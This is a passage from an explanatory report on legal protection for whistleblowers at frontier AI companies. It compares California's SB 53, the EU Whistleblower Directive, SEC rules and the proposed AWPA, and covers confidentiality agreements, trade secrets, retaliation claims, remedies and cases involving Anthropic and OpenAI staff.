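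AIWI suggests that insiders may also qualify for protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if their information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. That requires a separate procedure and, in AIWI's view, a lawyer. This route could become more relevant to AI companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

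AIWI says someone in California might still contact Brussels for its confidentiality, technical expertise and power to enforce the law. These are good reasons, particularly for someone who can stay anonymous. But an engineer who is one of three people with access to the records should assume the company will work out who sent them.

If the engineer had done the same job in Dublin on an Irish contract, the Directive would have covered both the engineer and the recipient of the report.

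### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The press often uses the word "whistleblower" for people who made no report that these laws would protect. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Kanchwala (2026) covered his resignation under the headline *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He left two months before he would have received his stock options.

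Coxon may well have been a covered employee, but that alone would not have protected his posts under SB 53. The law protects reports only to certain officials and colleagues, and he posted his warning publicly on X. He also made a general judgement about the race between two companies, without identifying a law that either had broken or a particular model that was about to cause a catastrophe.

The lack of protection doesn't mean Coxon broke the law or chose badly. He had already resigned, so Anthropic couldn't fire him, and he wanted to persuade the public and politicians, whom a confidential report to the attorney general would not have reached. Senator Bernie Sanders responded the next day by promising a bill to pause AI development.

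If Coxon had seen a document showing that managers had dropped a promised safety test to meet a launch date, he could have made a protected report and also warned the public. While still at Anthropic, he could have sent the document to the attorney general and explained which part of the company's framework the managers had violated. He could then have resigned and published his general warning without mentioning the document. Nothing public suggests that he had such evidence.

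Two Anthropic employees replied to Coxon's posts in agreement. They took a legal risk that he had avoided by resigning, because they could lose their jobs and SB 53 doesn't protect a reply on X. Nothing suggests that Anthropic punished either of them.

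## Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Frontier developers normally make employees promise to keep company secrets, and OpenAI once made departing staff promise never to criticise it. Many employees also own shares they can sell only when the company allows it. None of these arrangements can lawfully stop employees from making certain reports to the authorities, but employees may not know that, or may not want to test it in court.

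| Instrument | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement (also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA) | Bans people from sharing nonpublic information | An engineer can't reveal unpublished test results |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Bans people from criticising the company | A former employee can't call the company's safety work careless |
| Power over shares | Lets the company cancel a former employee's shares or block their sale | A former employee who criticises the company can't sell shares worth $1 million |

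A non-disparagement agreement can restrict criticism that reveals nothing confidential, whereas a confidentiality agreement protects secrets. For example, a former employee could breach a non-disparagement agreement by writing that a developer's published safety framework is weak. A company with power over the critic's shares can punish them without suing, so no judge has to decide first whether the agreement was valid.

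### How much money is at stake

Employees usually earn their shares in stages, a process called vesting. Someone who leaves normally loses any unvested shares, as Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. Vested shares belong to the employee, but a company that isn't listed on a stock exchange can restrict their sale, so employees often have to wait for the company to organise a sale, known as a tender offer.

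Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported pay data for Anthropic, where the median engineer earns about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in shares or similar equity. The equity comes to roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year, or about $1 million to $1.3 million over four years, before any rise in the share price.

A threat to cancel a former employee's vested shares can deter criticism even if the company never carries it out. Suppose a former engineer has vested shares worth $1.2 million and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company would cancel them if the engineer criticized it publicly. By that estimate, the expected loss from speaking out is $120,000.

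A company's control over vested shares should weaken once it lists on a stock exchange, as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to do, because employees can then sell to anyone after an initial waiting period. Employees would still risk losing their unvested shares, and courts haven't settled how to compensate people for that loss.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used all three instruments on departing staff. Its exit agreement banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper revealed this in a Vox report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. In a follow-up story, reposted by North County Cruisers, Piper reported that OpenAI had given some people seven days to sign and threatened to exclude those who refused from future share sales.

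Anyone who signed had to keep the agreement secret, so the public was unlikely to hear of it until somebody refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 and did not sign. TIME put the equity he risked at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated it was around 85 percent of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise the company, but he still had to keep OpenAI's secrets because he had agreed to that when he joined.

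Piper's first story appeared on 17 May. The next day, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the relevant clause. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reported, and one of them disputed Altman's account of what he had known.

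OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May 2024, telling former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the non-disparagement clause from those papers and released most former staff from it. The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress the company had caused.

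The reversal removed the most obvious threat, the cancellation of shares, but it did not guarantee that a critic could sell those shares in the next tender offer.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, according to TIME. The four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

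The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. The table compares them with the position in December 2026.

| Request | What has changed since |
|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | OpenAI dropped the ban from its standard exit papers. SB 53 overrides such agreements only for certain reports |
| A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | SB 53 requires large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous internal process, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports. Neither has to involve an independent organisation |
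| A culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns with the public if they protect trade secrets | SB 53 doesn't protect public criticism. EU law protects public disclosures only in limited cases |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | EU law can protect this if the information reveals a breach. SB 53 doesn't |

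The signatories accepted limits on the fourth request. They wrote that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should raise concerns through it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to raise them publicly.

### The complaint to the SEC

The SEC, which regulates US financial markets, has a rule against agreements that stop people from contacting it. In a letter of 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers urged the agency to enforce this rule, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They had already filed a formal complaint.

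The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal regulators (The Star, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*, 2024). Such a requirement would force employees to tell the company about a report before making it. According to Legal Dive, the lawyers also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for regulators and that staff had to give up any whistleblower award, which the SEC can pay for a successful tip.

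Changing the exit agreement doesn't help people who signed the old one and still believe it prevents them from reporting. The lawyers therefore wanted the SEC to make OpenAI contact everyone who had signed and tell them they were free to report. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC said it doesn't comment on whether such complaints exist, and there appears to be no public record of the outcome.

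Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced AWPA, wrote to Altman a month after the lawyers' letter. He asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it (Grassley, 2024). The answer would have been useful, though a low number could mean either that staff had little to report or that they were afraid to ask.

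### Contract terms that cannot bind

Under Section 1107.1, SB 53's whistleblower section, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making the reports the section protects, according to the text on FindLaw. A developer can therefore break the law by putting such a term in a contract, even if it never enforces it. A separate clause bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting violations in ways that California's general whistleblower law protects.

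This ban, in section 1107.1, doesn't protect statements to the public, so a developer could still ask a departing safety researcher never to criticise it on television, provided the agreement doesn't restrict protected reports. Two whistleblower lawyers describe the ban more broadly in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), writing that SB 53 prohibits agreements that bar employees from speaking publicly. The section also doesn't mention former employees, so it may not help someone whose old employer tries to enforce an exit agreement.

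SEC Rule 21F-17 covers more people but applies only to possible violations of securities law. Nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from contacting the SEC's staff about one, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, except for some information protected by lawyer-client confidentiality. SEC staff can also speak directly to an employee who contacts them, without asking the company's lawyers.

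The SEC can fine a company under this rule even if the company has never acted against anyone. Legal Dive describes two cases from 2023. The investment firm D.E. Shaw paid $10 million because it had banned employees from sharing confidential information with outsiders, without an exception for SEC whistleblowers. Monolith Resources paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards.

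Rule 21F-17 would help an AI insider only if the report concerned securities law, for example, if a company had told investors it ran a safety test when it hadn't. Some lawyers question whether the SEC had the authority to adopt the rule. National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) found one decision on this question, in which a federal court in New York rejected the challenge.

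The Whistleblower Directive offers the strongest protection. Article 24 (EUR-Lex) requires member states to ensure that no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit a whistleblower's rights. An insider who reports under the Directive doesn't violate any restriction on disclosure, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. The same rule covers public disclosures that the Directive allows, so a non-disparagement agreement can't prevent them either. Member states must have penalties for anyone who hinders a report or brings a vexatious lawsuit against a whistleblower.

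AWPA, which Congress has not passed, would also stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to take away a worker's rights. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, AWPA would also override forced arbitration agreements, in which employees promise in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration hearings are usually closed, so other staff may never learn that a colleague accused the company of retaliation. Section 1107.1 doesn't mention arbitration, and federal law limits how far a state can ban it.

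AWPA would stop a company from using an agreement against someone who has made a protected report, but Gitau and colleagues point out that it would not ban terms that discourage people from reporting. The 2024 case illustrates this weakness. A company could leave an unenforceable clause in its contracts for years without penalty, and only employees who knew their rights would ignore it. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17.

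| | Bans the restrictive term itself | Rules out forced arbitration | Protects statements to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, for covered employees | No | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes, for reports to the SEC | No | No |
| Whistleblower Directive | Says the term can't limit protected rights, and requires penalties for hindering reports | Yes, if agreed before the dispute | In limited cases |
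| AWPA (not yet law) | No, but stops the company from relying on it after a protected report | Yes | No |

### When a report can include trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's architecture (its internal design) is a typical example. Even if a confidentiality agreement is overridden, the company can still sue the insider under trade-secret law, which applies without a contract.

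The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in some kinds of report. According to the text in the US Code, the disclosure must meet three conditions:

- It goes to a federal, state or local government official, or to an attorney.
- The insider makes it in confidence.
- Its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

People can also include trade secrets in a court filing if they file it under seal. The immunity covers criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law. Any individual can use it, including the contractors and outside evaluators that SB 53 leaves out.

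Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that does neither can't recover its legal fees or extra damages from an employee it failed to tell. The lawyer Steven Grimes describes the first case in which a court granted the immunity. A dismissed manager had kept company trade secrets and given some of them to her attorney, and the court protected that disclosure.

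SB 53 lets a covered employee warn the attorney general about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only for reporting suspected violations of law. A tester who reports such a danger is therefore safer describing what the model did and leaving out how it works.

The act also mentions only federal, state and local officials, so an engineer in San Francisco who sends a model's architecture to the AI Office doesn't clearly have immunity. Criminal law adds to the risk, because stealing a trade secret with the intention or knowledge that this will benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for ordinary trade secret theft. A prosecution over an honest safety report seems unlikely, but the engineer would be wise to show the document to a lawyer first, since the immunity covers that disclosure.

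The Whistleblower Directive allows insiders to disclose trade secrets if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to reveal a breach. According to the text on EU Monitor, such a disclosure is also lawful under the EU's trade-secrets rules, which allow any disclosure that EU or national law permits. An engineer in Dublin can therefore send trade secrets to the AI Office with legal protection that an engineer in San Francisco may lack.

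### A document with too much in it

Suppose an engineer finds the 40-page launch review for the model whose biological-weapons test nobody ran. A table on page 31 lists the test as "not run" and gives the launch date as the reason. Pages 5 to 22 describe the model's architecture and training methods, which competitors would want to know.

California's attorney general needs page 31 of the review, the title page with the date and version number, and any page that identifies the model. The engineer could send those pages, list the ones left out, and say where the company keeps the full review. Investigators could then subpoena the rest. The pages sent don't describe the model's architecture, so the company would have little basis for a trade-secret claim.

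If the engineer sent all 40 pages in confidence, the Defend Trade Secrets Act might still protect the engineer, because it doesn't explicitly limit a report to what is necessary. But the company could argue that 18 pages of architecture had nothing to do with a missing test, so the engineer hadn't disclosed those pages "solely" to report it.

An engineer in Dublin would have more trouble defending the disclosure of those 18 pages, because the Directive does require reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary. It would be easier to defend if the breach concerned the architecture itself. For example, if the company had given the AI Office technical documentation that described a different design, pages 5 to 22 would be the best evidence that it had lied.

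### The companies' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to protect their trade secrets. A rival that learns how a model works can save months of research, foreign states may try to steal the weights, and publishing a secret cannot be undone.

Secrecy also helps colleagues to speak frankly. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the spirit of the "Right to Warn" letter was sensible but called its request about confidential information a serious error. He argued that AI companies had let their staff discuss the dangers of AI in public because staff kept confidential information to themselves. If safety researchers claimed a right to disclose it, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

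A strong argument against letting each employee decide what to publish is that people will report fewer problems to a safety team they don't trust. But a confidential report to a regulator doesn't make the information public, and the EU Whistleblower Directive forbids authorities to use or disclose trade secrets beyond what they need to follow up a report. Companies already know that officials could see their internal messages through a subpoena or lawsuit, and this hasn't stopped their engineers from writing to each other.

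Sending secret documents to a regulator still carries some risk, because every extra copy could be stolen and the regulator's systems may be less secure than the developer's. Insiders therefore have good reason to send three pages instead of 40, and authorities have reason to improve their security before they ask insiders for technical files.

### What stays unprotected

An insider can make a protected report and still be liable for how they obtained the evidence. The Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't excuse unlawful access to documents. Under the Directive, insiders aren't liable for obtaining the information they report unless doing so was a crime in itself. An engineer who opens the launch review with their own account is therefore in a much better position than one who uses a colleague's password.

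The Directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information. An engineer who edited page 31 to make the company look worse could face a penalty even if the rest of the report was true.

The easiest mistake is probably taking more files than the report needs. Suppose the engineer copies page 31 and then downloads 5,000 other files to a personal drive in case they are useful later. The US immunity covers disclosing a trade secret in a report, but it doesn't expressly cover keeping a private collection of them. The Directive leaves insiders liable for acts that weren't necessary to reveal the breach. The company could sue the engineer over the 5,000 files and also give them as its reason for dismissal.

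## Proving retaliation and getting a remedy

Retaliation is any harmful step that an employer takes against someone because of a protected disclosure. The hardest part to prove is normally that the employer acted because of the disclosure, since a company that fires a whistleblower will usually give another reason, such as the 5,000 extra files. Even an insider who wins may recover much less than the dismissal cost them, because a court may not replace lost shares.

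### A claim, step by step

Suppose an evaluation engineer in California tells the attorney general on 1 March that nobody ran the biological-weapons test. On 12 April the company fires the engineer for "poor communication". The table shows what a retaliation claim would involve.

| Step | In this example | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | The engineer had reasonable cause to believe the company broke SB 53, and told the attorney general | A dated copy of the report |
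| Employer's knowledge | Managers knew or suspected that the engineer had reported it | Messages between managers |
| Adverse act | The company fired the engineer | The dismissal letter |
| Causal link | The report played some part in the decision | Six weeks between report and dismissal, good reviews before it |
| Employer's defence | The company would have fired the engineer anyway | Written warnings from before 1 March |

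Safety staff whose job is to find problems can still be whistleblowers under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. The employment lawyer Smith (2026) explains in *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law* that reporting a violation counts even if it is one of the employee's duties, and even if the recipient already knew about the violation. The employee's motive doesn't matter either.

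A company can't retaliate for a report it doesn't know about, and anonymity makes it harder to prove that the company knew. But section 1102.5 also protects employees whose managers believe they have reported a violation or may report one, so someone fired on a mistaken suspicion has a claim even if they never reported anything. The law also protects employees whose relative made a report, which partly fills the gap that SB 53 leaves for couples who both work in AI.

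Section 1107.1, SB 53's whistleblower section, bans retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information, according to the text on FindLaw. It doesn't mention employees who are only suspected of disclosing it. A safety tester punished because managers wrongly suspected them of warning about a catastrophic danger might therefore have no claim if the danger involved no violation of law.

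Dismissal is the clearest adverse act, but Smith also lists bad reviews that don't fit an employee's record, worse assignments, exclusion from meetings and denial of the support an employee needs to do the job. For an AI researcher, denial of support could mean losing access to the computing cluster. Several small slights can together count as an adverse act, and a resignation can also count if the company made working conditions intolerable.

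### Who has to prove what

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so California requires the engineer to show only that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, meaning that it played some part but need not have been the main reason. If a manager wrote "two missed deadlines, and now this business with the state", that would probably be enough, even if the deadlines mattered more.

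The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than "more likely than not", that it would have fired the engineer anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 both work this way. The California Supreme Court confirmed the test for section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) and rejected a test from discrimination cases that is harder for employees to meet.

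Timing can make retaliation easier for the engineer to prove. Since 2024, according to Smith, the law has presumed retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a report under section 1102.5, and the employer has to rebut this. The engineer lost the job after 42 days, which is within that window. An employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91, but the engineer could still use other evidence, such as inconsistent explanations or milder treatment of colleagues who did the same thing. Section 1107.1 contains no such presumption, so a tester who warned of a danger that broke no law may need that evidence from the start.

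The company's defence either defeats the whole claim or fails entirely. The company might show that it found the 5,000 downloaded files in February, before the report, and had fired four other people that year for similar downloads. A jury might accept that the report also annoyed managers but conclude that the company would have fired the engineer anyway. The engineer would then recover nothing. In 2025 a California appeal court held that an employee in this position can't recover legal fees either.

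Insiders have less to prove under the Whistleblower Directive. Under Article 21, someone who shows they made a protected report and then suffered harm doesn't have to prove any link between the two. The court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds for its action. The presumption has no 90-day limit. The Directive doesn't specify how strong the employer's evidence must be, so that depends on national rules.

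AWPA would use the contributing-factor test and then shift the burden to the employer. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add California's 90-day presumption.

### Remedies and penalties

The table compares the remedies an insider could get by winning a retaliation claim. The California entries come from Smith and FindLaw, and the AWPA entries come from Gitau and colleagues.

| | California | Whistleblower Directive | AWPA (not yet law) |
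|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the job | Yes | Depends on national law | Yes |
| Lost pay | Back pay, plus future pay if a return is impractical | Full compensation, under national law | Double back pay with interest |
| Other money | Damages for distress, punitive damages in the worst cases, legal fees | Depends on national law | Compensatory damages, including legal costs |
| Court order while the case continues | Yes | Yes, under national law | No |
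| Penalty for retaliation | Up to $10,000 per employee for each violation | Each member state sets its own | None |
| Time limit | Three years to sue, one year to complain to the Labor Commissioner | Depends on national law | Six years, or three from discovering key facts if that is later, but never more than ten |

California's $10,000 penalty for retaliation goes to the employee, but it is tiny for a frontier developer. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. LawAI contrasts the penalty with the maximum of $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A large developer that skips a test it promised in its framework could therefore pay up to 100 times as much for skipping the test as for firing the person who reported it.

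Damages from a lawsuit are a greater threat to the company, and an early court order may be worth more to the employee than either. Under section 1107.1, a covered employee can ask for a temporary order after showing reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal doesn't suspend the order, so the company can't keep the employee out simply by appealing. It can still discipline the employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. According to LawAI, employees who aren't covered can ask for similar orders if they report a violation of SB 53.

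AWPA's strongest features are double back pay and long time limits. A researcher fired in March 2027 would normally have until March 2033 to bring a claim. If the researcher discovered an email in March 2032 that revealed the real reason for the firing, the deadline would move to March 2035. If the researcher discovered it in 2036, the ten-year cap would set the deadline at March 2037.

But the bill has no fines for companies and no way for whistleblowers to keep their jobs during the case. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide yearly revenue for each violation, or up to $5 million for a company with $500 million in revenue. They also want courts to have the power to issue temporary orders, and criminal penalties for individuals who deliberately retaliate. A percentage fine would deter a large developer far better than $10,000, though companies would also risk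 larger fines in cases where a manager had mixed motives.

In the EU, the Directive's preamble mentions reinstatement as one possible remedy, but the binding text leaves the form of compensation to national law. Ireland, for example, lets a dismissed whistleblower seek reinstatement or compensation of up to five years' pay. Punishing a whistleblower is also a crime there, with penalties of up to €250,000 in fines and two years in prison. The engineer in Dublin therefore has a stronger position than the Directive's general wording suggests.

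### What happens to unvested shares

Suppose a researcher earns $260,000 a year and has a share grant worth $1.2 million, a quarter of which vests each year. The company fires the researcher after one year, when $900,000 of the grant is still unvested. Two years later, the researcher wins the case and returns to work, having missed $520,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares, a total of $1.12 million.

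| Award | If back pay leaves out shares | If back pay includes shares |
|---|---|---|
| California: back pay plus the $10,000 penalty | $530,000 | $1.13 million |
| AWPA: double back pay | $1.04 million | $2.24 million |

These sums leave out interest, legal fees, other damages and any pay from a new job. If shares don't count toward the award, the California award covers less than half of the loss, and AWPA's double award falls $80,000 short. If the share price had tripled, the missed shares would be worth $1.8 million, and AWPA's award would cover about 45 percent of the loss.

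A new job could make the shares an even larger part of the loss, because courts usually subtract what a dismissed employee earns elsewhere. If the researcher found work at the same salary after three months, the lost salary would be only $65,000, while the missed shares would still be worth $600,000. If the new employer also offered shares, the former employer would ask the court to subtract those too.

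AWPA doesn't specify whether back pay includes shares. Gitau and colleagues think an employee could probably recover vested shares, but that the law on unvested shares is unsettled. Some courts have awarded damages for lost stock options, while others have called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a court held that stock options are not "wages". Gitau and colleagues want the bill to define back pay as including "equity or equity-like compensation". They point out that a payout of $600,000 means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on shares for its staff.

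A separate claim for compensatory damages might recover some of what back pay leaves out, so the left-hand column may not be the final result. But a researcher deciding whether to report a problem can't rely on recovering more, and the uncertainty is greatest for senior staff with the largest grants.

### Visas

Dismissal can cause problems that money can't solve. Many researchers at American developers, for example, are on visas that depend on their employer. Someone on an H-1B, the most common work visa for skilled staff, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, while a court case can take years.

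California's whistleblower law protects employees whatever their immigration status, but a state court can't extend a federal visa. AWPA doesn't mention visas. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation when it follows a protected report. If the worker made a credible showing, the federal government would have to let them stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. Most importantly, the worker would get this help before winning the case, when it could still keep them in the country.

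### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not published details. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement of 9 October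 that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they don't believe their dealings with outsiders ever went beyond the mandates of their jobs. They also deny leaking to The Information for an article about models that are harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

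Each of them gives a different account of what happened:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
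- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter explains that she had been given access for recruiting, that IT failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes.

These accounts are partly compatible with OpenAI's. "Mishandled sensitive information" could describe the same conversations that Korbak considers part of his job. If so, the dispute may be about what OpenAI's rules allowed at the time, and dated policies and messages could help settle it.

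### Whether telling an outside evaluator counts

Sharing information with METR was probably not a protected disclosure under SB 53. Section 1107.1 protects only reports to certain officials, managers and covered colleagues who can investigate the problem, and METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

Korbak could answer that OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, so METR had the authority the law requires. That argument fits the rule's purpose, but the text requires the investigator to be "another covered employee". Section 1102.5 has similar limits. It also protects information given to a public body conducting an investigation, which would cover testimony to the attorney general but not a conversation with a private evaluator.

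Korbak could therefore be right about why OpenAI fired him and still lose a claim under SB 53. If OpenAI fired him only for how he talked to METR, it did not punish him for something the law protects.

A better argument would be that he or Balesni had given the same information to managers. The letter says that Balesni discussed his work with board members and senior executives. If he told them something that gave reasonable cause to believe there was a violation or a catastrophic danger, that conversation could be a protected disclosure. He would still have to show that it contributed to his dismissal, and that OpenAI did not act only because of what he told outsiders.

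European law wouldn't automatically protect a report to an evaluator either, but the Directive lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer gave an evaluator that role, staff could report breaches to it with protection. OpenAI's researchers instead asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would prevent some disputes, but a company could write them very narrowly.

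### What each side would have to prove

If the researchers relied on section 1107.1, they would first have to show that they were covered employees. All three seem likely to qualify, given their safety work. The table sets out the harder questions.

| | What the researcher would have to prove | What OpenAI would have to prove if the researcher succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He reported a violation or catastrophic danger to a protected recipient, and this contributed to his dismissal | It would have fired him anyway for how he handled information with METR |
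| Balesni | His warnings to managers or board members qualified, and contributed to his dismissal | It would have fired him anyway for what he shared with outsiders |
| Wang | She made a protected disclosure, separate from the email incident, that contributed to her dismissal | It would have fired her anyway for accessing the email |

Nothing public shows that any of them made a report that clearly meets these conditions. General safety work, or support for slowing AI development, isn't enough. Wang's case also shows how important ordinary records are. IT tickets should show when she asked for her access to the executive's email to be removed, and login records should show what she opened. If the records support her account, OpenAI would have to explain why it dismissed her for an accident she had reported herself. Its defence would be much stronger if they show repeated access.

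If OpenAI dismissed the researchers on 1 October, the 90-day presumption could apply to any protected report they made under section 1102.5 on or after 3 July, a period that includes the whole Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI would then want to show that its inquiry into the researchers' conduct began before any such report, or that it had dismissed others for comparable breaches.

In an opinion piece for Fortune, Koch and two co-authors note that Sam Altman had called employee-like access for outside evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September, and that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, which promised outside audits. The contrast is awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't help a retaliation claim much, because courts look at the time between a protected report and the dismissal.

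California had also served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. Section 1102.5 would protect the researchers if OpenAI fired them because it expected them to give the state evidence of a violation. The timing alone can't show that this was the reason, and none of the three has publicly said it was.

The researchers had not publicly filed a retaliation claim by early December 2026. If OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October, they have until October 2027 to complain to the Labor Commissioner and until October 2029 to sue under section 1102.5. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance won't decide whether the dismissals were lawful.

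If they sue, they could ask for a temporary order, and a judge applying section 1107.1 would have to consider the effect on their colleagues. Their letter says that current employees have become afraid to speak. But that fear would not be enough, because the judge would first need reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had punished a protected disclosure, and that step is missing.

### The January 2026 dismissal

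In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led its product policy team and had opposed the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the company had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

SB 53 would probably not help her, because sexual content in a chatbot is far from the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Under section 1102.5, she would have to show that she had warned managers of a suspected violation of law, such as a breach of rules that protect children, and that the warning contributed to her dismissal. Arguing that the product was a bad idea would not be enough. If she could show both, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her over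 the discrimination complaint anyway.

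## Evidence on whether insider reporting works

Most of the evidence on insider reporting concerns corporate fraud, where employees expose a substantial minority of known cases and rewards seem to raise that share. There is no comparable record for AI. The laws are new, and much of what outsiders know about AI insiders comes from one advocacy group and the companies' own survey answers.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

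In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In 82 percent of the cases where employees came forward under their own names, they lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

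Rewards appeared to make a large difference. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. The US government pays for much of the country's health care, and the False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show what share of all frauds insiders catch.

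Advocates often quote a higher figure. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a 2018 law review article for the claim that whistleblower protections uncover 40 percent of fraud and internal audits only 16.5 percent. Those numbers closely match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which tips of all kinds uncovered 39 percent of cases. Only about half of the tips came from employees, so employee tips uncovered roughly 20 percent of cases, which is close to what Dyck and colleagues found.

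A false claim that staff ran the biological-weapons test is a lot like accounting fraud, because the company's records can disprove it. The fraud studies are a reasonable guide to such cases, but a much weaker one to disputes over whether a model is too dangerous to release, since experts may disagree even after seeing every document.

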